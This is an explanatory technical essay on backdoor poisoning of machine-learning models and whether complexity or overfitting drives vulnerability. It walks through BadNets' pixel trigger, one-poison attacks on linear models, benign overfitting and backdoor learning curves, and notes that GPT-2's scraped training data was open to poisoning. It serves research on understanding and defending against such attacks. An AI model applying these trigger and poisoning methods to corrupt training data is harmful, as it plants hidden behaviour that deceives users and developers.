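# Model complexity, overfitting and vulnerability to backdoor poisoning

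## Backdoor poisoning, overfitting and what model complexity means

Backdoor poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker adds marked examples to the data, usually with false labels, so that the trained model gives an output of the attacker's choosing whenever the mark appears in its input. The model behaves normally on all other inputs. The attack is practical because developers gather training data from places they cannot fully check. In *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) give the example of GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI trained on web pages that at least three Reddit users had interacted with. Anyone with a few Reddit accounts could have added text to that data.

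Some models are easier to backdoor than others, and it is not settled why. One plausible cause is flexibility. A very flexible model can fit individual training examples closely, which is how overfitting happens, and it seems likely to fit a handful of planted examples in the same way. If so, whatever makes a model overfit also makes it easy to backdoor, and the usual remedies for overfitting should also defend against backdoors.

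But a backdoored model doesn't look overfitted. An overfitted model scores well on its training data and worse on fresh test data, while a backdoored model typically does as well on test data as one trained on clean data. So either the backdoor has nothing to do with overfitting, or it is a kind of overfitting that an ordinary test cannot detect.

### A backdoor in one pixel

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, described what NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists as the first backdoor poisoning attack. They used MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and an ordinary neural network that read those digits with 99.5% accuracy. Their trigger, the mark that activates the backdoor, was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner. They picked training images at random, copied them, lit the corner pixel in each copy and changed the label.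 In one version of the attack, they raised each copy's label by one, so a marked 3 was labelled 4. They then added the copies to the training set and retrained the same network.

The poison fraction is the share of training samples that carry the trigger. Adding 100 marked copies to a set of 1,000 images gives a poison fraction of 100/1,100, or about 9%, while adding the same 100 copies to a set of 100,000 gives about 0.1%. The fraction and the absolute number of marked copies can lead to different conclusions about how hard an attack is.

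Clean accuracy is accuracy on test inputs without the trigger. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that receive the attacker's chosen label. The backdoored network of Gu and colleagues misclassified 0.48% of clean test images on average, compared with 0.50% for the honestly trained network. Its attack success rate was 99.44%. The attack still worked when marked images made up 10% of the training set. Raising that fraction made the backdoor more reliable but reduced clean accuracy somewhat.

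How both numbers can be so good at once can be seen in a simple linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel's brightness by a weight and adds up a score for each class. Gu and colleagues had checked that the corner pixel is dark in every clean image. If dark counts as zero, that pixel's weight can take any value without changing the prediction for any clean image, and only the marked copies in the training data affect it. Testing on any number of clean images therefore cannot distinguish the backdoored classifier from one without the backdoor that differs only in that weight.

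This toy case makes the link between flexibility and vulnerability less obvious, because some backdoors need very little flexibility. A linear classifier is about as rigid as classifiers get, yet it can learn a backdoor that assigns every marked image to one class. It cannot learn the attack that shifts every digit's label up by one, because the lit pixel adds the same amount to a class's score whatever digit is in the picture. That attack needs a more flexible model.

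Gu and colleagues imagined the harder attack as a combination of three networks: one for the true labels, one for the false labels, and one to detect the trigger and choose between them. An attacker who cannot change the victim's architecture needs the original network to imitate all three. They found that it could, and that some of the filters (small pattern detectors) in its first layer responded specifically to the trigger.

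### Other kinds of poisoning

Some poisoning attacks lower the test score. *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of the field by Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), defines indiscriminate poisoning as poisoning in which the attacker tries to cause as many errors as possible on clean test data. Others call this an availability attack. NIST observes that monitoring standard performance metrics usually reveals it, because the metrics drop so far.

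In subpopulation poisoning, the attacker tries to make the model fail only on a chosen group of similar, ordinary inputs, without altering anything at test time. With 126 planted points, Jagielski and colleagues produced a 74% error rate on one such group in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, while accuracy outside the group stayed about the same. A backdoor instead affects any input to which the attacker has added the trigger, and is meant to leave the model correct on all natural inputs. The distinction matters for evidence about model size. In *Fragile Giants*, Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) study subpopulation attacks and warn that findings about single-trigger backdoors do not necessarily extend to them, and there is no reason to think it is safer to infer from subpopulation attacks to backdoors.

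### Overfitting, bias and variance

A model overfits when it fits its training data, including the noise, better than it fits new data from the same source. The textbook example is a set of points scattered around a wave. A straight line misses the wave, so it fits both the training points and new points badly. A curve wiggly enough to pass through every training point has no training error, but it predicts new points poorly because it has followed the noise. A curve of intermediate complexity predicts them best. *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (Neal, 2019) describes a common measure of overfitting called the generalization gap, which is the expected error on data from the source minus the error on the training set.

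Images with a lit corner pixel do not come from the source that produced the clean digits, so a generalization gap measured without them can be tiny even when the backdoor works perfectly.

For squared error, statisticians can split the expected error into parts. Let f(x) be the true value at an input x, and let the observed label be y = f(x) + ε, where the noise ε has mean zero and variance σ². Write h_S(x) for the prediction of a model trained on the training set S. Since S is a random draw, another draw would give another model. Averaging over training sets and over the noise gives

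$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-h_S(x))^2\big]=\underbrace{\big(\mathbb{E}_S[h_S(x)]-f(x)\big)^2}_{\text{bias}^2}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S\big[(h_S(x)-\mathbb{E}_S[h_S(x)])^2\big]}_{\text{variance}}+\sigma^2 .$$

Bias is the method's systematic error, the distance between its average prediction and the truth. Variance is the spread of its predictions over different training sets. The last term is noise that no model can remove. The error of a particular prediction is the sum of the noise, the gap between the truth and the average prediction, and the gap between the average prediction and that particular one. Squaring this sum and averaging gives the formula, because the cross terms average to zero.

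Suppose the true value at x is 2, and three equally likely training sets lead to predictions of 1, 3 and 5. The average prediction is 3, so the squared bias is 1. The variance is (4 + 0 + 4)/3, or 8/3. The mean squared distance from the true value is (1 + 1 + 9)/3, or 11/3, which equals the squared bias plus the variance.

A rigid method tends to have high bias and low variance, and a flexible one the reverse. As flexibility grows, bias at first falls faster than variance rises, so test error goes down. Later, variance rises faster than bias falls and test error climbs again, which produces the classical U-shaped curve. This curve describes some methods very well, including k-nearest neighbours, which averages the labels of the k closest training points. Its variance shrinks in proportion to 1/k when the training inputs are held fixed, and experiments show a clear U as k changes.

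Neural networks fit the bias-variance tradeoff less well. Neal measured bias and variance in networks of increasing width and found that both can fall together. Squared error separates cleanly into bias and variance terms, but Neal notes that the usual classification losses do not. Backdoor success is a classification outcome, since a triggered image either gets the attacker's label or doesn't. Arguments that explain backdoors by bias and variance therefore use the intuition behind the decomposition and cannot simply calculate with it.

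### What "complexity" has meant

The horizontal axis of the U-shaped curve usually carries the label "complexity", and people have put quite different things on it.

| Measure | What it is | More complex when |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty strength | The weight λ on a term, such as the sum of squared coefficients, that training adds to the loss to keep the function simple | λ is smaller |
| Kernel width | In a kernel method, the distance over which one training point affects predictions; the setting γ rises as the width shrinks | the width is smaller (γ is larger) |
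| Number of epochs | Passes over the training set | there are more |
| Parameter count | Adjustable numbers in the model | there are more |
| Effective degrees of freedom | How strongly the fitted predictions respond to the training labels, expressed as an equivalent number of parameters | the figure is higher |
| Memorization capacity | The number of irrelevant sets of inputs that a model class can label arbitrarily while still classifying ordinary data correctly | the figure is higher |

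*Backdoor Learning Curves* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), the paper behind the overfitting hypothesis, uses the first four. It varies λ and γ in simple classifiers. For neural networks, it compares 10 epochs of training with 50, and ResNet18, a common image network, with the larger ResNet50. It treats all of these as ways to control a single quantity, the complexity of the learned decision function. This is a reasonable working assumption, but the measures can move in opposite directions.

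In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) fitted 10 data points with a sum of randomly chosen bent lines, first using 40 lines and then 4,000. The norm of the coefficients, a measure of their overall size, fell from about 695 to about 159, and the fitted curve looked smoother. The second model is a hundred times more complex by parameter count, but much simpler by the size of its coefficients, which is what a penalty on squared coefficients limits. The larger model had many more candidate curves that pass through the data, so the fitting procedure could find a smoother one.

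Belkin and colleagues also drew attention to double descent, a pattern in which test error follows the classical U as parameters increase, peaks around the point where the model can just fit every training example, and then falls again. In *A U-turn on Double Descent*, Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) argue that, at least outside neural networks, this apparent contradiction of the U-shaped curve comes from using parameter count to measure complexity. In their decision tree experiment, Belkin and colleagues first added leaves to a single tree, then, once it could grow no further, added parameters by averaging over more trees. Curth and colleagues plotted the two changes separately, and neither curve had a second descent. They also computed an effective number of parameters for predictions on unseen inputs, which stops increasing once the model fits the training data exactly. Plotted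 against that measure, test error is again roughly U-shaped. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) also cautions that parameter count may be a poor measure of complexity in non-linear models.

A large model can also be designed to behave like a small one. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, fits a polynomial with powers up to the fifteenth and a penalty that grows with the power. If the data lie on a straight line, the fit with the lowest sum of error and penalty is a straight line. The model uses higher powers only when they reduce the error enough to outweigh their penalty. At every training set size he tested, this model did as well as or better than both a second-order polynomial and an unpenalized fifteenth-order one.

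A result about backdoors that holds for one measure of complexity may not hold for another. Even if weakening the penalty makes a classifier easier to backdoor, a network with more parameters is not necessarily easier to backdoor than one with fewer, although both changes are described as making a model "more complex".

### The hypothesis and its rivals

In *Backdoor Learning Curves*, Cinà and colleagues state the hypothesis while explaining their choice of settings, writing that "a high complexity may also lead to higher importance to outlying samples". They count backdoor samples among the outliers and conclude that complexity crucially affects a model's capacity to learn backdoors. Treating these samples as outliers seems plausible, because a marked image of a 3 with the label 4 has a bright pixel that no clean image has, and its label contradicts the rest of the picture.

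One view is that a backdoor is possible when a model class has spare capacity to memorize, meaning that it can classify the ordinary data correctly and still label some irrelevant inputs however the attacker likes. A rival view is that the model learns the trigger as it would any other easy feature, because the trigger predicts its label so reliably in the poisoned training set. On this view, the backdoor is not an overfitted outlier.

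The disagreement has practical consequences. If the marked samples are hard to fit, the model should learn them late in training, and a stronger penalty should help keep it from learning them. If the backdoor is instead an easy feature, the model should learn it early, and a penalty mild enough to preserve the useful features may well preserve the backdoor too.

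## How overfitting is related to sensitivity to outliers

The overfitting hypothesis assumes that a model flexible enough to overfit also gives outlying samples a lot of influence. A short proof shows that this is exactly true for one family of methods. But the result is about averages over ordinary samples, while a backdoor depends on how a few unusual samples affect predictions on other inputs.

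### Self-influence and the optimism formula

A linear smoother is a method whose predictions are weighted sums of the training labels. If y is the list of n training labels and ŷ is the list of predictions at the same n inputs, then ŷ = Hy, where the matrix H depends on the inputs but not on the labels. Least squares, k-nearest-neighbour averaging and ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on the sum of squared coefficients) are all linear smoothers.

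If the label of sample i rises by 1 and nothing else changes, the prediction at that sample rises by H_ii, the i-th diagonal entry of H. This is the sample's self-influence, which statisticians call leverage. When a k-nearest-neighbour average counts each training point as its own neighbour, every self-influence is 1/k. A method that reproduces every training label has a self-influence of 1 at every training sample.

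The diagonal entries of H sum to its trace, also called the effective degrees of freedom. For least squares with p independent features, the trace is p. Under a penalty it need not be a whole number, because each direction that the penalty shrinks without eliminating adds a fraction of a degree, as *Effective Degrees of Freedom* (2013) explains.

To connect this with overfitting, suppose that each label is y_i = μ_i + ε_i, where the noise terms ε_i are independent with mean zero and variance σ². Now draw a second label y_i* at the same input, with fresh noise. The model's squared errors on the new label and the old one are, on average,

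$$\mathbb{E}(y_i^*-\hat y_i)^2=\sigma^2+\mathbb{E}(\hat y_i-\mu_i)^2,$$

$$\mathbb{E}(y_i-\hat y_i)^2=\sigma^2+\mathbb{E}(\hat y_i-\mu_i)^2-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(y_i,\hat y_i).$$

The training error has the extra term because the prediction has partly followed the noise in the old label. Since ŷ_i is a weighted sum of labels with independent noise, only the sample's own label contributes to the covariance, which equals σ²H_ii. Subtracting the second line from the first and averaging over the samples gives

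$$\text{expected gap}=\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\,\mathrm{trace}(H).$$

Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning*, credit this formula to the statistician Bradley Efron and note that the version with covariances holds for any fitting method, linear or not.

The trace divided by n is the average self-influence, so the gap is 2σ² times the average self-influence. With 100 samples and a noise variance of 1, a straight line with two coefficients has a gap of 0.04, and a model with 20 coefficients has a gap of 0.4. A curve through every point has a gap of 2, because its training error is zero and its error on fresh labels includes the noise in both the old and new labels.

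But a few extreme samples can have little effect on the average self-influence. In a training set of 10,000, one sample with a self-influence of 1 adds only 0.0001 to the average. A model could therefore memorize a handful of poisoned samples completely while hardly overfitting by this measure.

H doesn't contain the labels, so an image of a 3 mislabelled as a 4 has no more self-influence than the same image with the right label. A sample has high self-influence when its input is unusual, and a trigger can make an input unusual.

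### A feature that only one sample has

Ridge regression chooses the weights that minimize the sum of squared errors plus c times the sum of squared weights. Suppose one feature has the value a on a single training sample and zero on all the others, like the corner pixel in the attack by Gu and colleagues. To keep the algebra short, let that sample have no other active features. The weight w on the feature then appears only in

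$$(y-aw)^2+c\,w^2 ,$$

which is smallest at w = ay/(a² + c). The prediction at the sample is aw, or a²/(a² + c) times its label, so the sample's self-influence is a²/(a² + c).

With a = 1 and a weak penalty of c = 0.1, the self-influence is 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and the model nearly reproduces the label. With c = 10, it is 1/11, or about 0.09, and the label has little effect on the model's prediction for that sample. Other active features could only raise the sample's self-influence.

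In this example, self-influence also measures the strength of the backdoor. Any new input in which the feature has the value a gets the same amount, aw, added to its prediction, and inputs without the feature are unaffected. The attacker can compensate for a strong penalty by using a brighter trigger at test time. With c = 10, the weight is only 1/11 of the label, but a trigger 11 times as bright restores the full effect. If pixel values are capped, the attacker can plant more copies instead.

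### How a penalty limits the effect of one sample

A similar limit holds for many other losses (a loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is). Let training minimize

$$F(w)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell_i(w)+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2 ,$$

where each ℓ_i is a convex, or bowl-shaped, loss on one sample. The gradient of ℓ_i says how hard that sample pulls on the weights and in which direction. Assume that its length is never more than G.

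At the minimizer w, the pulls of all the samples and the penalty cancel out. Deleting one sample removes a pull of at most G/n, so at w the remaining forces add up to at most G/n. Let w′ be the new minimizer, where they cancel again. The penalty makes the net force grow by at least 2λ for every unit of distance from w′. So 2λ times the distance between w and w′ is at most G/n, or

$$\lVert w-w'\rVert\le\frac{G}{2\lambda n}.$$

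Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, proved this for kernel methods, including support vector machines. Support vector machines use the hinge loss, which is zero for a sample on the correct side of the boundary by at least the required margin and otherwise grows in proportion to the shortfall. If every feature vector has length at most κ, then G is at most κ, and deleting one sample changes any prediction by at most κ²/(2λn).

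With κ = 1, λ = 0.01 and 10,000 samples, the limit for one sample is 0.005, on a scale where the two classes are labeled −1 and +1. Weakening the penalty to λ = 0.0001 raises the limit to 0.5. These limits add up over samples, so they restrict a large group of poisoned samples much less than a single one.

Bousquet and Elisseeff also extend the link between overfitting and self-influence beyond linear smoothers. Retraining a model after swapping one training sample for a new point from the same source usually lowers the loss at the new point, because the model has now trained on it. They prove that the average decrease equals the expected generalization gap, because a training point and a fresh point from the same source differ only in whether the model trained on them. The result doesn't require linearity or squared error, only a training method that treats all samples alike. However, it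 is an average over ordinary samples, and poisoned samples come from a different source.

### What robust statistics adds

Robust statistics is the study of how much an estimate changes when a small share of the data comes from a different distribution. One of its main tools is the influence function, which measures how quickly a fitted model changes as one sample's weight increases slightly. Cook and Weisberg used influence functions to diagnose regressions in the early 1980s, and Cinà and colleagues later adapted them to backdoors.

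In *On Robustness Properties of Convex Risk Minimization Methods for Pattern Recognition*, Christmann and Steinwart (2004) gave conditions under which the influence function of a regularized classifier exists and stays bounded. Their examples include support vector machines and logistic regression with a kernel. A later paper on regression, Christmann and Steinwart (2007), *Consistency and robustness of kernel-based regression in convex risk minimization*, has a formula that shows what the influence depends on. For a planted sample with input x and label y, the part that the attacker controls is

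$$-L'(y,f(x))\;S^{-1}\Phi(x).$$

Here L′ is the slope of the loss at the sample, which is large when the label disagrees strongly with the prediction. Φ(x) is the input's feature vector. S combines the curvature of the penalty, 2λ, with the curvature of the loss on the rest of the data. In a direction where the other feature vectors have almost no component, the loss contributes almost no curvature, so only the penalty limits the sample's effect. This limit is proportional to 1/(λn), as in the stability bound.

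With squared error, the slope of the loss is unbounded, so a single extreme label can distort the fit by any amount. Christmann and Steinwart showed this with 101 points scattered around a straight line, with inputs between −5 and 5. Moving one label to 100 distorted a squared-error fit much more than a fit whose loss grows only linearly. In classification, the label has to be one of the classes, so an attacker can't use an extreme label and must manipulate the input instead.

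Christmann and Steinwart also added up to three samples at an input of 100, far from the other data, with the label 0. These had a large effect on a straight-line fit, but a flexible fit with a Gaussian kernel stayed stable because its flexibility confined their effect to nearby inputs. This local effect protects clean accuracy, but it is also what a backdoor attacker wants. Triggered inputs lie in a region with almost no training data. Christmann and Steinwart conclude that one can't in general hope for robust predictions in such a region, because a single added sample can have a big effect there if the class of functions is rich enough.

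### How one long sample can defeat the penalty

The stability bound assumes a ceiling on the gradient norm G. In a linear model, the gradient grows with the norm of the input, and the attacker chooses the poisoned input. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) uses this to prove that one poisoned sample with a large enough norm can backdoor a regularized linear model.

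Their classifier gives an input x the score f·x and predicts the class +1 if the score is not negative. Training minimizes ½‖f‖² plus C times the sum of the hinge losses. A larger C means weaker regularization, and λ in the earlier notation is 1/(2Cn). Suppose there is a direction that the clean data never use, such as a pixel that is always dark. The attacker adds one sample of length r in that direction, with the label +1. The classifier's weight v in that direction then affects only

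$$\tfrac12 v^2+C\max(0,\,1-rv).$$

If r is greater than 1/√C, the minimum is at v = 1/r, and the poisoned sample gets a score of exactly 1. If clean scores lie between −B and B, the attacker can add B times the poisoned vector to any test input. This raises the score by B, so the classifier assigns the input to class +1. As with the dark corner pixel, the extra weight has no effect on clean inputs.

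The attack is consistent with the stability bound and changes the prediction by the full amount the bound allows. Under the bound, a sample of length r can change the prediction at that sample by at most r²/(2λn), which equals Cr² and reaches 1 when r = 1/√C. With λ = 0.01 and 10,000 samples, the poisoned sample has to be about 14 units long. A penalty 100 times as strong makes the required length 10 times as long, so regularization makes the attack harder but can't rule it out while the attacker is free to choose the length. In the linear case, capping the length of inputs would be more effective.

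An attacker who doesn't know of an unused direction can pick one at random, since a random direction in a space with many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to most data. If R is the length of the longest clean input and τ is the largest cosine between the poisoned sample and any clean one, the attack provably works when

$$r>\tfrac12\Big(n\tau R+\sqrt{n^2\tau^2R^2+4/C}\Big).$$

This grows with n because, in the worst case, every clean sample pulls the other way.

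In practice, much shorter samples were enough. Peinemann and colleagues tested linear models and ordinary neural networks on five classification data sets, and one poisoned sample gave an attack success rate of 100%. For CIFAR-10 and a spam-detection set, the poisoned sample was no longer than the longest clean input. But the CIFAR-10 trigger was about four times that length, so a simple check on inputs could catch it. Peinemann and colleagues do not analyze detection, and their proof for neural networks needs further assumptions, including very wide layers.

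### Memorizing a sample without affecting other inputs

Self-influence measures how a training sample affects the model's prediction on that same sample. A backdoor has to change predictions on other inputs, which the model has never seen and which share only the trigger with the poisoned samples. The two effects were equal in the one-feature example, but they can be very different.

*How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) describes an extreme case in which a classifier returns the recorded label for any input in the training set and the true label for everything else. The classifier memorizes every mislabelled sample, but the wrong labels don't affect its output on any other input. Even if an attacker filled its training set with marked images, the mark would not change its output on a new image.

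In kernel methods, the width of the kernel affects how far a poisoned sample's influence spreads. A Gaussian kernel measures the similarity of two inputs at distance d as exp(−γd²), so a larger γ means a narrower kernel. In kernel ridge regression with a penalty c, a poisoned sample far from all the clean data has a self-influence of 1/(1 + c) for any γ. Its influence on a triggered input a distance of 1 away is exp(−γ)/(1 + c), which is about 90% of its self-influence when γ = 0.1 and less than 0.01% when γ = 10.

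A narrower kernel (larger γ) counts as more complex, so in this example the more complex function memorizes the poisoned sample as well as the simpler one but makes a much less effective backdoor. Real cases are less clear because a narrower kernel also weakens the influence of nearby clean samples, which helps the attacker. We therefore can't tell from the algebra alone whether a larger γ helps or hurts a backdoor.

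### Models that fit noise and still predict well

Double descent further complicates the link between overfitting and sensitivity, because a model that already reproduces all the noise can predict better with more parameters. Patil and colleagues fitted 100 noisy samples by least squares with between 1 and 300 features, choosing the solution with the smallest coefficients when many fitted the data exactly. As the number of features grew, the effective degrees of freedom rose to 100 and then stayed there.

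That had to happen, because any model that reproduces its training labels has a self-influence of 1 at every sample. The optimism formula therefore gives all such models the same gap, 2σ², whether they predict well or badly. The formula is still correct, but it compares old and new labels at the training inputs, while users care about the error at new inputs. Patil and colleagues define a second version of degrees of freedom for new inputs. This version falls again beyond 100 features, and the model with the best predictions is fairly simple by that measure.

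In benign overfitting, a model fits noisy labels exactly and still predicts almost as well as possible. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) distinguishes the label noise a model stores from the noise it expresses in predictions at new inputs. Nikolaou generated 4,096 samples whose labels depended on one feature, added 16 irrelevant features, flipped about 15% of the labels, and trained five methods that all fitted practically every label. Expressed information measures how unpredictable a model's answer at a new input is when the training set is redrawn.

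| Method | Expressed information (bits) | Error above the best achievable (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Memorize-and-smooth | 0.007 | 0.1 |
| Random forest | 0.045 | 0.5 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.406 | 6.4 |
| 1-nearest neighbour | 0.642 | 12.5 |
| Decision tree (full depth) | 0.660 | 13.1 |

Nikolaou proves that every method which fits all its labels stores the same amount of label noise, about 2,437 bits here. The methods differ only in how much that noise affects their predictions on new inputs. To demonstrate this, he built memorize-and-smooth, which looks up training inputs in a table and classifies everything else by majority vote among samples with the same value of the relevant feature. It would ignore a trigger in one of the other 16 features, but only because he specified which feature was relevant.

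A method that has to find the relevant feature itself can overfit benignly and still be easy to backdoor. Suppose every input has a shared feature s, equal to +1 or −1, that gives its true label, and a private feature with the value 1 that no other input has. There are 100 training samples, 10 of them mislabelled. Many choices of weights fit all 100 labels, and the one with the smallest sum of squares gives the shared feature the weight

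$$v=\frac{\sum_i s_iy_i}{n+1}=\frac{90-10}{101}\approx0.79 .$$

Each private weight makes up the difference between its sample's label and this common prediction. A new input has its own private feature, on which the model has put no weight, so the model predicts 0.79 times s. It therefore classifies every new input correctly, even though it has memorized 10 wrong labels.

A mislabelled sample with s = −1 and the label +1 has a private weight of 1 + 0.79 = 1.79. If an attacker adds that sample's private feature to a new input with s = −1, the prediction becomes −0.79 + 1.79 = +1. The wrong labels are harmless on clean inputs because the model has stored them in features that clean inputs lack. A trigger is such a feature, which an attacker can add to an input. A backdoor with no effect on clean accuracy can therefore be an ordinary case of benign overfitting.

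The example has more features than samples. Most proofs of benign overfitting also require this, and according to *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces* (2026), almost all such results for neural networks require far more dimensions than data points. That paper studies data of fixed dimension, where fitting the noise harms predictions. Real networks also share features between samples much more than the example does, so the example shows that backdoors can arise this way but not that they usually do.

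### Noisy labels and small perturbations

Sanyal and colleagues tested whether benign overfitting remains benign when someone tampers with the inputs. They measured adversarial error, the share of test inputs for which some small perturbation causes a wrong prediction.

Their main theorem rests on an observation about clean data that lie in small balls of radius ρ, each containing a single class. If some share of the labels is wrong at random, a large enough training set will have at least one mislabelled sample in every ball. A model that fits all its labels is wrong at that sample, and every other point in the ball is within 2ρ of it. For 10 equally likely balls and 1% wrong labels, about 5,300 samples are enough to make every test input vulnerable with 95% probability. This applies to any model that fits the data, even the lookup classifier, because the adversary only has to move an input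 onto a mislabelled sample.

In their first experiment, Sanyal and colleagues made 4,000 training samples by adding random noise to one MNIST image of a 0 and one of a 1. They then flipped some of the labels and trained a four-layer network. When the added noise was slight, the samples in each class were so alike that the network couldn't memorize the wrong labels, and both test error and adversarial error stayed low. With much more added noise, the network used the differences between samples to fit every label. For a range of label-noise levels, its test error stayed close to zero while its adversarial error rose sharply. Most of the successful adversarial examples were close to mislabelled training samples.

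On the full MNIST set, adversarial error again rose sharply with label noise, while ordinary test error rose much more slowly. In another experiment, 15% of the training images were given random labels. A normally trained network fitted every label. A network with adversarial training, which means training on perturbed images, failed to fit 997 labels, 994 of which were random. It still fitted most of the random labels, since 15% of MNIST's 60,000 training images is 9,000.

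On CIFAR-10, the training images that adversarially trained networks got wrong had higher self-influence than other training images of the same class. Self-influence measures how much more likely a classifier is to get a sample right after training on it. Some of the misclassified images were mislabelled, while others were rare but correctly labelled, and memorizing rare examples can improve test accuracy.

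Later work supports the main finding but narrows it. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) proves a stronger version of the theorem. Its experiments also show that human labelling mistakes do less damage than uniformly random errors at the same rate. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) proves that fitting noise can make adversarial error very large even when the true function is robust to perturbation.

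Random label errors create a weaker kind of vulnerability than a backdoor. They leave scattered weak spots, and the adversary has to search for the right perturbation for each input. A backdoor attacker wants a single trigger that works on every input, so the poisoned samples have to share a feature that the model can use.

*Deep lifts* (2026) studies a setting closer to poisoning, in which an adversary looks at the training inputs, chooses which labels to corrupt and changes each by up to a fixed amount. The paper proves an upper limit on the error of neural networks that fit all the corrupted labels. If the share of corrupted labels stays constant as the data grow, this limit levels off at a value proportional to that share. A poison fraction of 0.1% would then add little to the error on clean inputs. However, the guarantee covers only inputs from the clean source, so it would be consistent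 with an attack success rate of 100% on triggered inputs.

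## The view that complex decision functions learn backdoors faster

A penalty on a model's weights limits how far a few unusual samples can move its predictions, but a backdoor usually relies on many samples that share a trigger. Cinà and colleagues tested whether penalties also help against backdoors. With simple classifiers, a strong penalty blocked most of the backdoor and left clean accuracy high. This result is the best evidence for the overfitting hypothesis. Their results for neural networks also support the hypothesis but are harder to interpret.

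### Adding the poisoned samples gradually

An ordinary poisoning experiment compares a model trained on poisoned data with one trained on clean data. Cinà and colleagues also looked at what lies between the two. They multiplied the loss on the poisoned samples by a number β between 0 and 1, and chose the weights w that minimize

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell_i(w)+\beta\sum_{j=1}^{m}\hat\ell_j(w)+\lambda\,\Omega(w).$$

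Here ℓ_i is the loss on clean sample i, ℓ̂_j is the loss on poisoned sample j with the attacker's label, and Ω is a penalty such as the sum of squared weights. The poisoned samples have no effect on training at β = 0 and count as much as the clean ones at β = 1. The formula sums the losses instead of averaging them, so this λ is on a different scale from the one in the stability bound.

The backdoor learning curve plots the model's loss on triggered test inputs, measured against the attacker's label, as β, the weight on the poisoned samples, goes from 0 to 1. If the curve drops steeply at small β, the model learns the backdoor even when the poisoned samples have little weight. Cinà and colleagues call this fast learning. Every point on the curve comes from a fully trained model, so the curve doesn't show whether a model learns the backdoor early or late in training.

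They illustrate the idea with a support vector machine on a small two-dimensional data set. The loss on triggered inputs became low only when β was close to 1 with λ = 10, but at a much smaller β with λ = 1.

### The slope of the curve

To get a single number for a model's vulnerability, Cinà and colleagues use the slope of the curve at β = 0. They find it from the fact that the gradient of the training objective is zero at the minimum:

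$$\sum_i\nabla\ell_i(w)+\beta\sum_j\nabla\hat\ell_j(w)+\lambda\nabla\Omega(w)=0.$$

As β increases, the weights have to move in a way that keeps this sum at zero. Differentiating with respect to β therefore gives

$$\sum_j\nabla\hat\ell_j(w)+H\,\frac{dw}{d\beta}=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{dw}{d\beta}=-H^{-1}\sum_j\nabla\hat\ell_j(w),$$

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the whole objective, including the penalty. If L is the total loss on the triggered test inputs and ℓ̂_t is the loss on one of them, the chain rule gives

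$$\frac{dL}{d\beta}\Big|_{\beta=0}=-\sum_t\sum_j\nabla\hat\ell_t^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla\hat\ell_j .$$

Each term in the double sum is the influence of one poisoned training sample on one triggered test input, in the form that Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought to deep learning in 2017. The slope is the total of these influences.

The raw slope can be any size, so Cinà and colleagues rescale it to lie between −1 and 1:

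$$\theta=-\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{dL}{d\beta}\Big|_{\beta=0}\right).$$

This θ is the backdoor learning slope. The minus sign makes it positive when the loss falls. A value near 0 means that giving the poisoned samples a little weight hardly changes the loss. The arctangent compresses large values, so a raw slope of −10 becomes 0.94 and one of −100 becomes 0.994.

The earlier ridge example, with a feature that no clean sample has, shows what the slope depends on. Suppose that m poisoned samples now have the value 1 on that feature and the label 1. With a penalty c, the weight on the feature is βm/(βm + c), and the squared error on a triggered input is

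$$\left(\frac{c}{c+\beta m}\right)^2 .$$

The raw slope at β = 0 is −2m/c. For one poisoned sample, θ is about 0.97 when c = 0.1 and about 0.13 when c = 10. Ten times as many poisoned samples exactly offset a penalty ten times as strong.

In this example, the slope must fall as the penalty rises, whether the model is learning a trigger or a useful feature. A low slope under a strong penalty is therefore weak evidence on its own. The important question is whether a penalty can block the backdoor and still let the model learn its proper task.

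### Experiments with simple classifiers

Cinà and colleagues tested this on nine pairs of classes, three each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of the photograph collection ImageNet. The pairs included 7 against 1, airplane against frog, and tench (a fish) against truck. Each pair had 1,500 training images and 500 test images. The classifiers were logistic regression, a ridge classifier, and support vector machines with and without a Gaussian kernel. Their inputs were raw pixels for MNIST and, for the photographs, features from AlexNet, an older, pretrained image network.

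The trigger was a random 3×3 patch in the lower right corner for MNIST, an 8×8 patch for CIFAR-10, and a pattern spread over the whole image for Imagenette. The poison fraction was 10%, or about 150 images, except in experiments that varied it. The attack swapped the two classes. Each class had its own patch, because a linear classifier can't learn such a swap from a single patch.

They tried ten values of λ for each linear classifier. For the Gaussian kernel they combined ten values of λ with five of γ, which gave 50 settings. In the 2021 workshop version of the paper, Cinà and colleagues give attack success rates for one strong and one weak penalty on each linear classifier:

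| Task | Classifier | Strong penalty | Attack success | Weak penalty | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 7 vs 1 | Logistic regression | λ = 10 | 28% | λ = 0.01 | 96% |
| MNIST, 7 vs 1 | Support vector machine | λ = 100 | 19% | λ = 0.1 | 96% |
| MNIST, 7 vs 1 | Ridge | λ = 1,000 | 3% | λ = 1 | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, airplane vs frog | Logistic regression | λ = 1,000 | 42% | λ = 0.1 | 93% |
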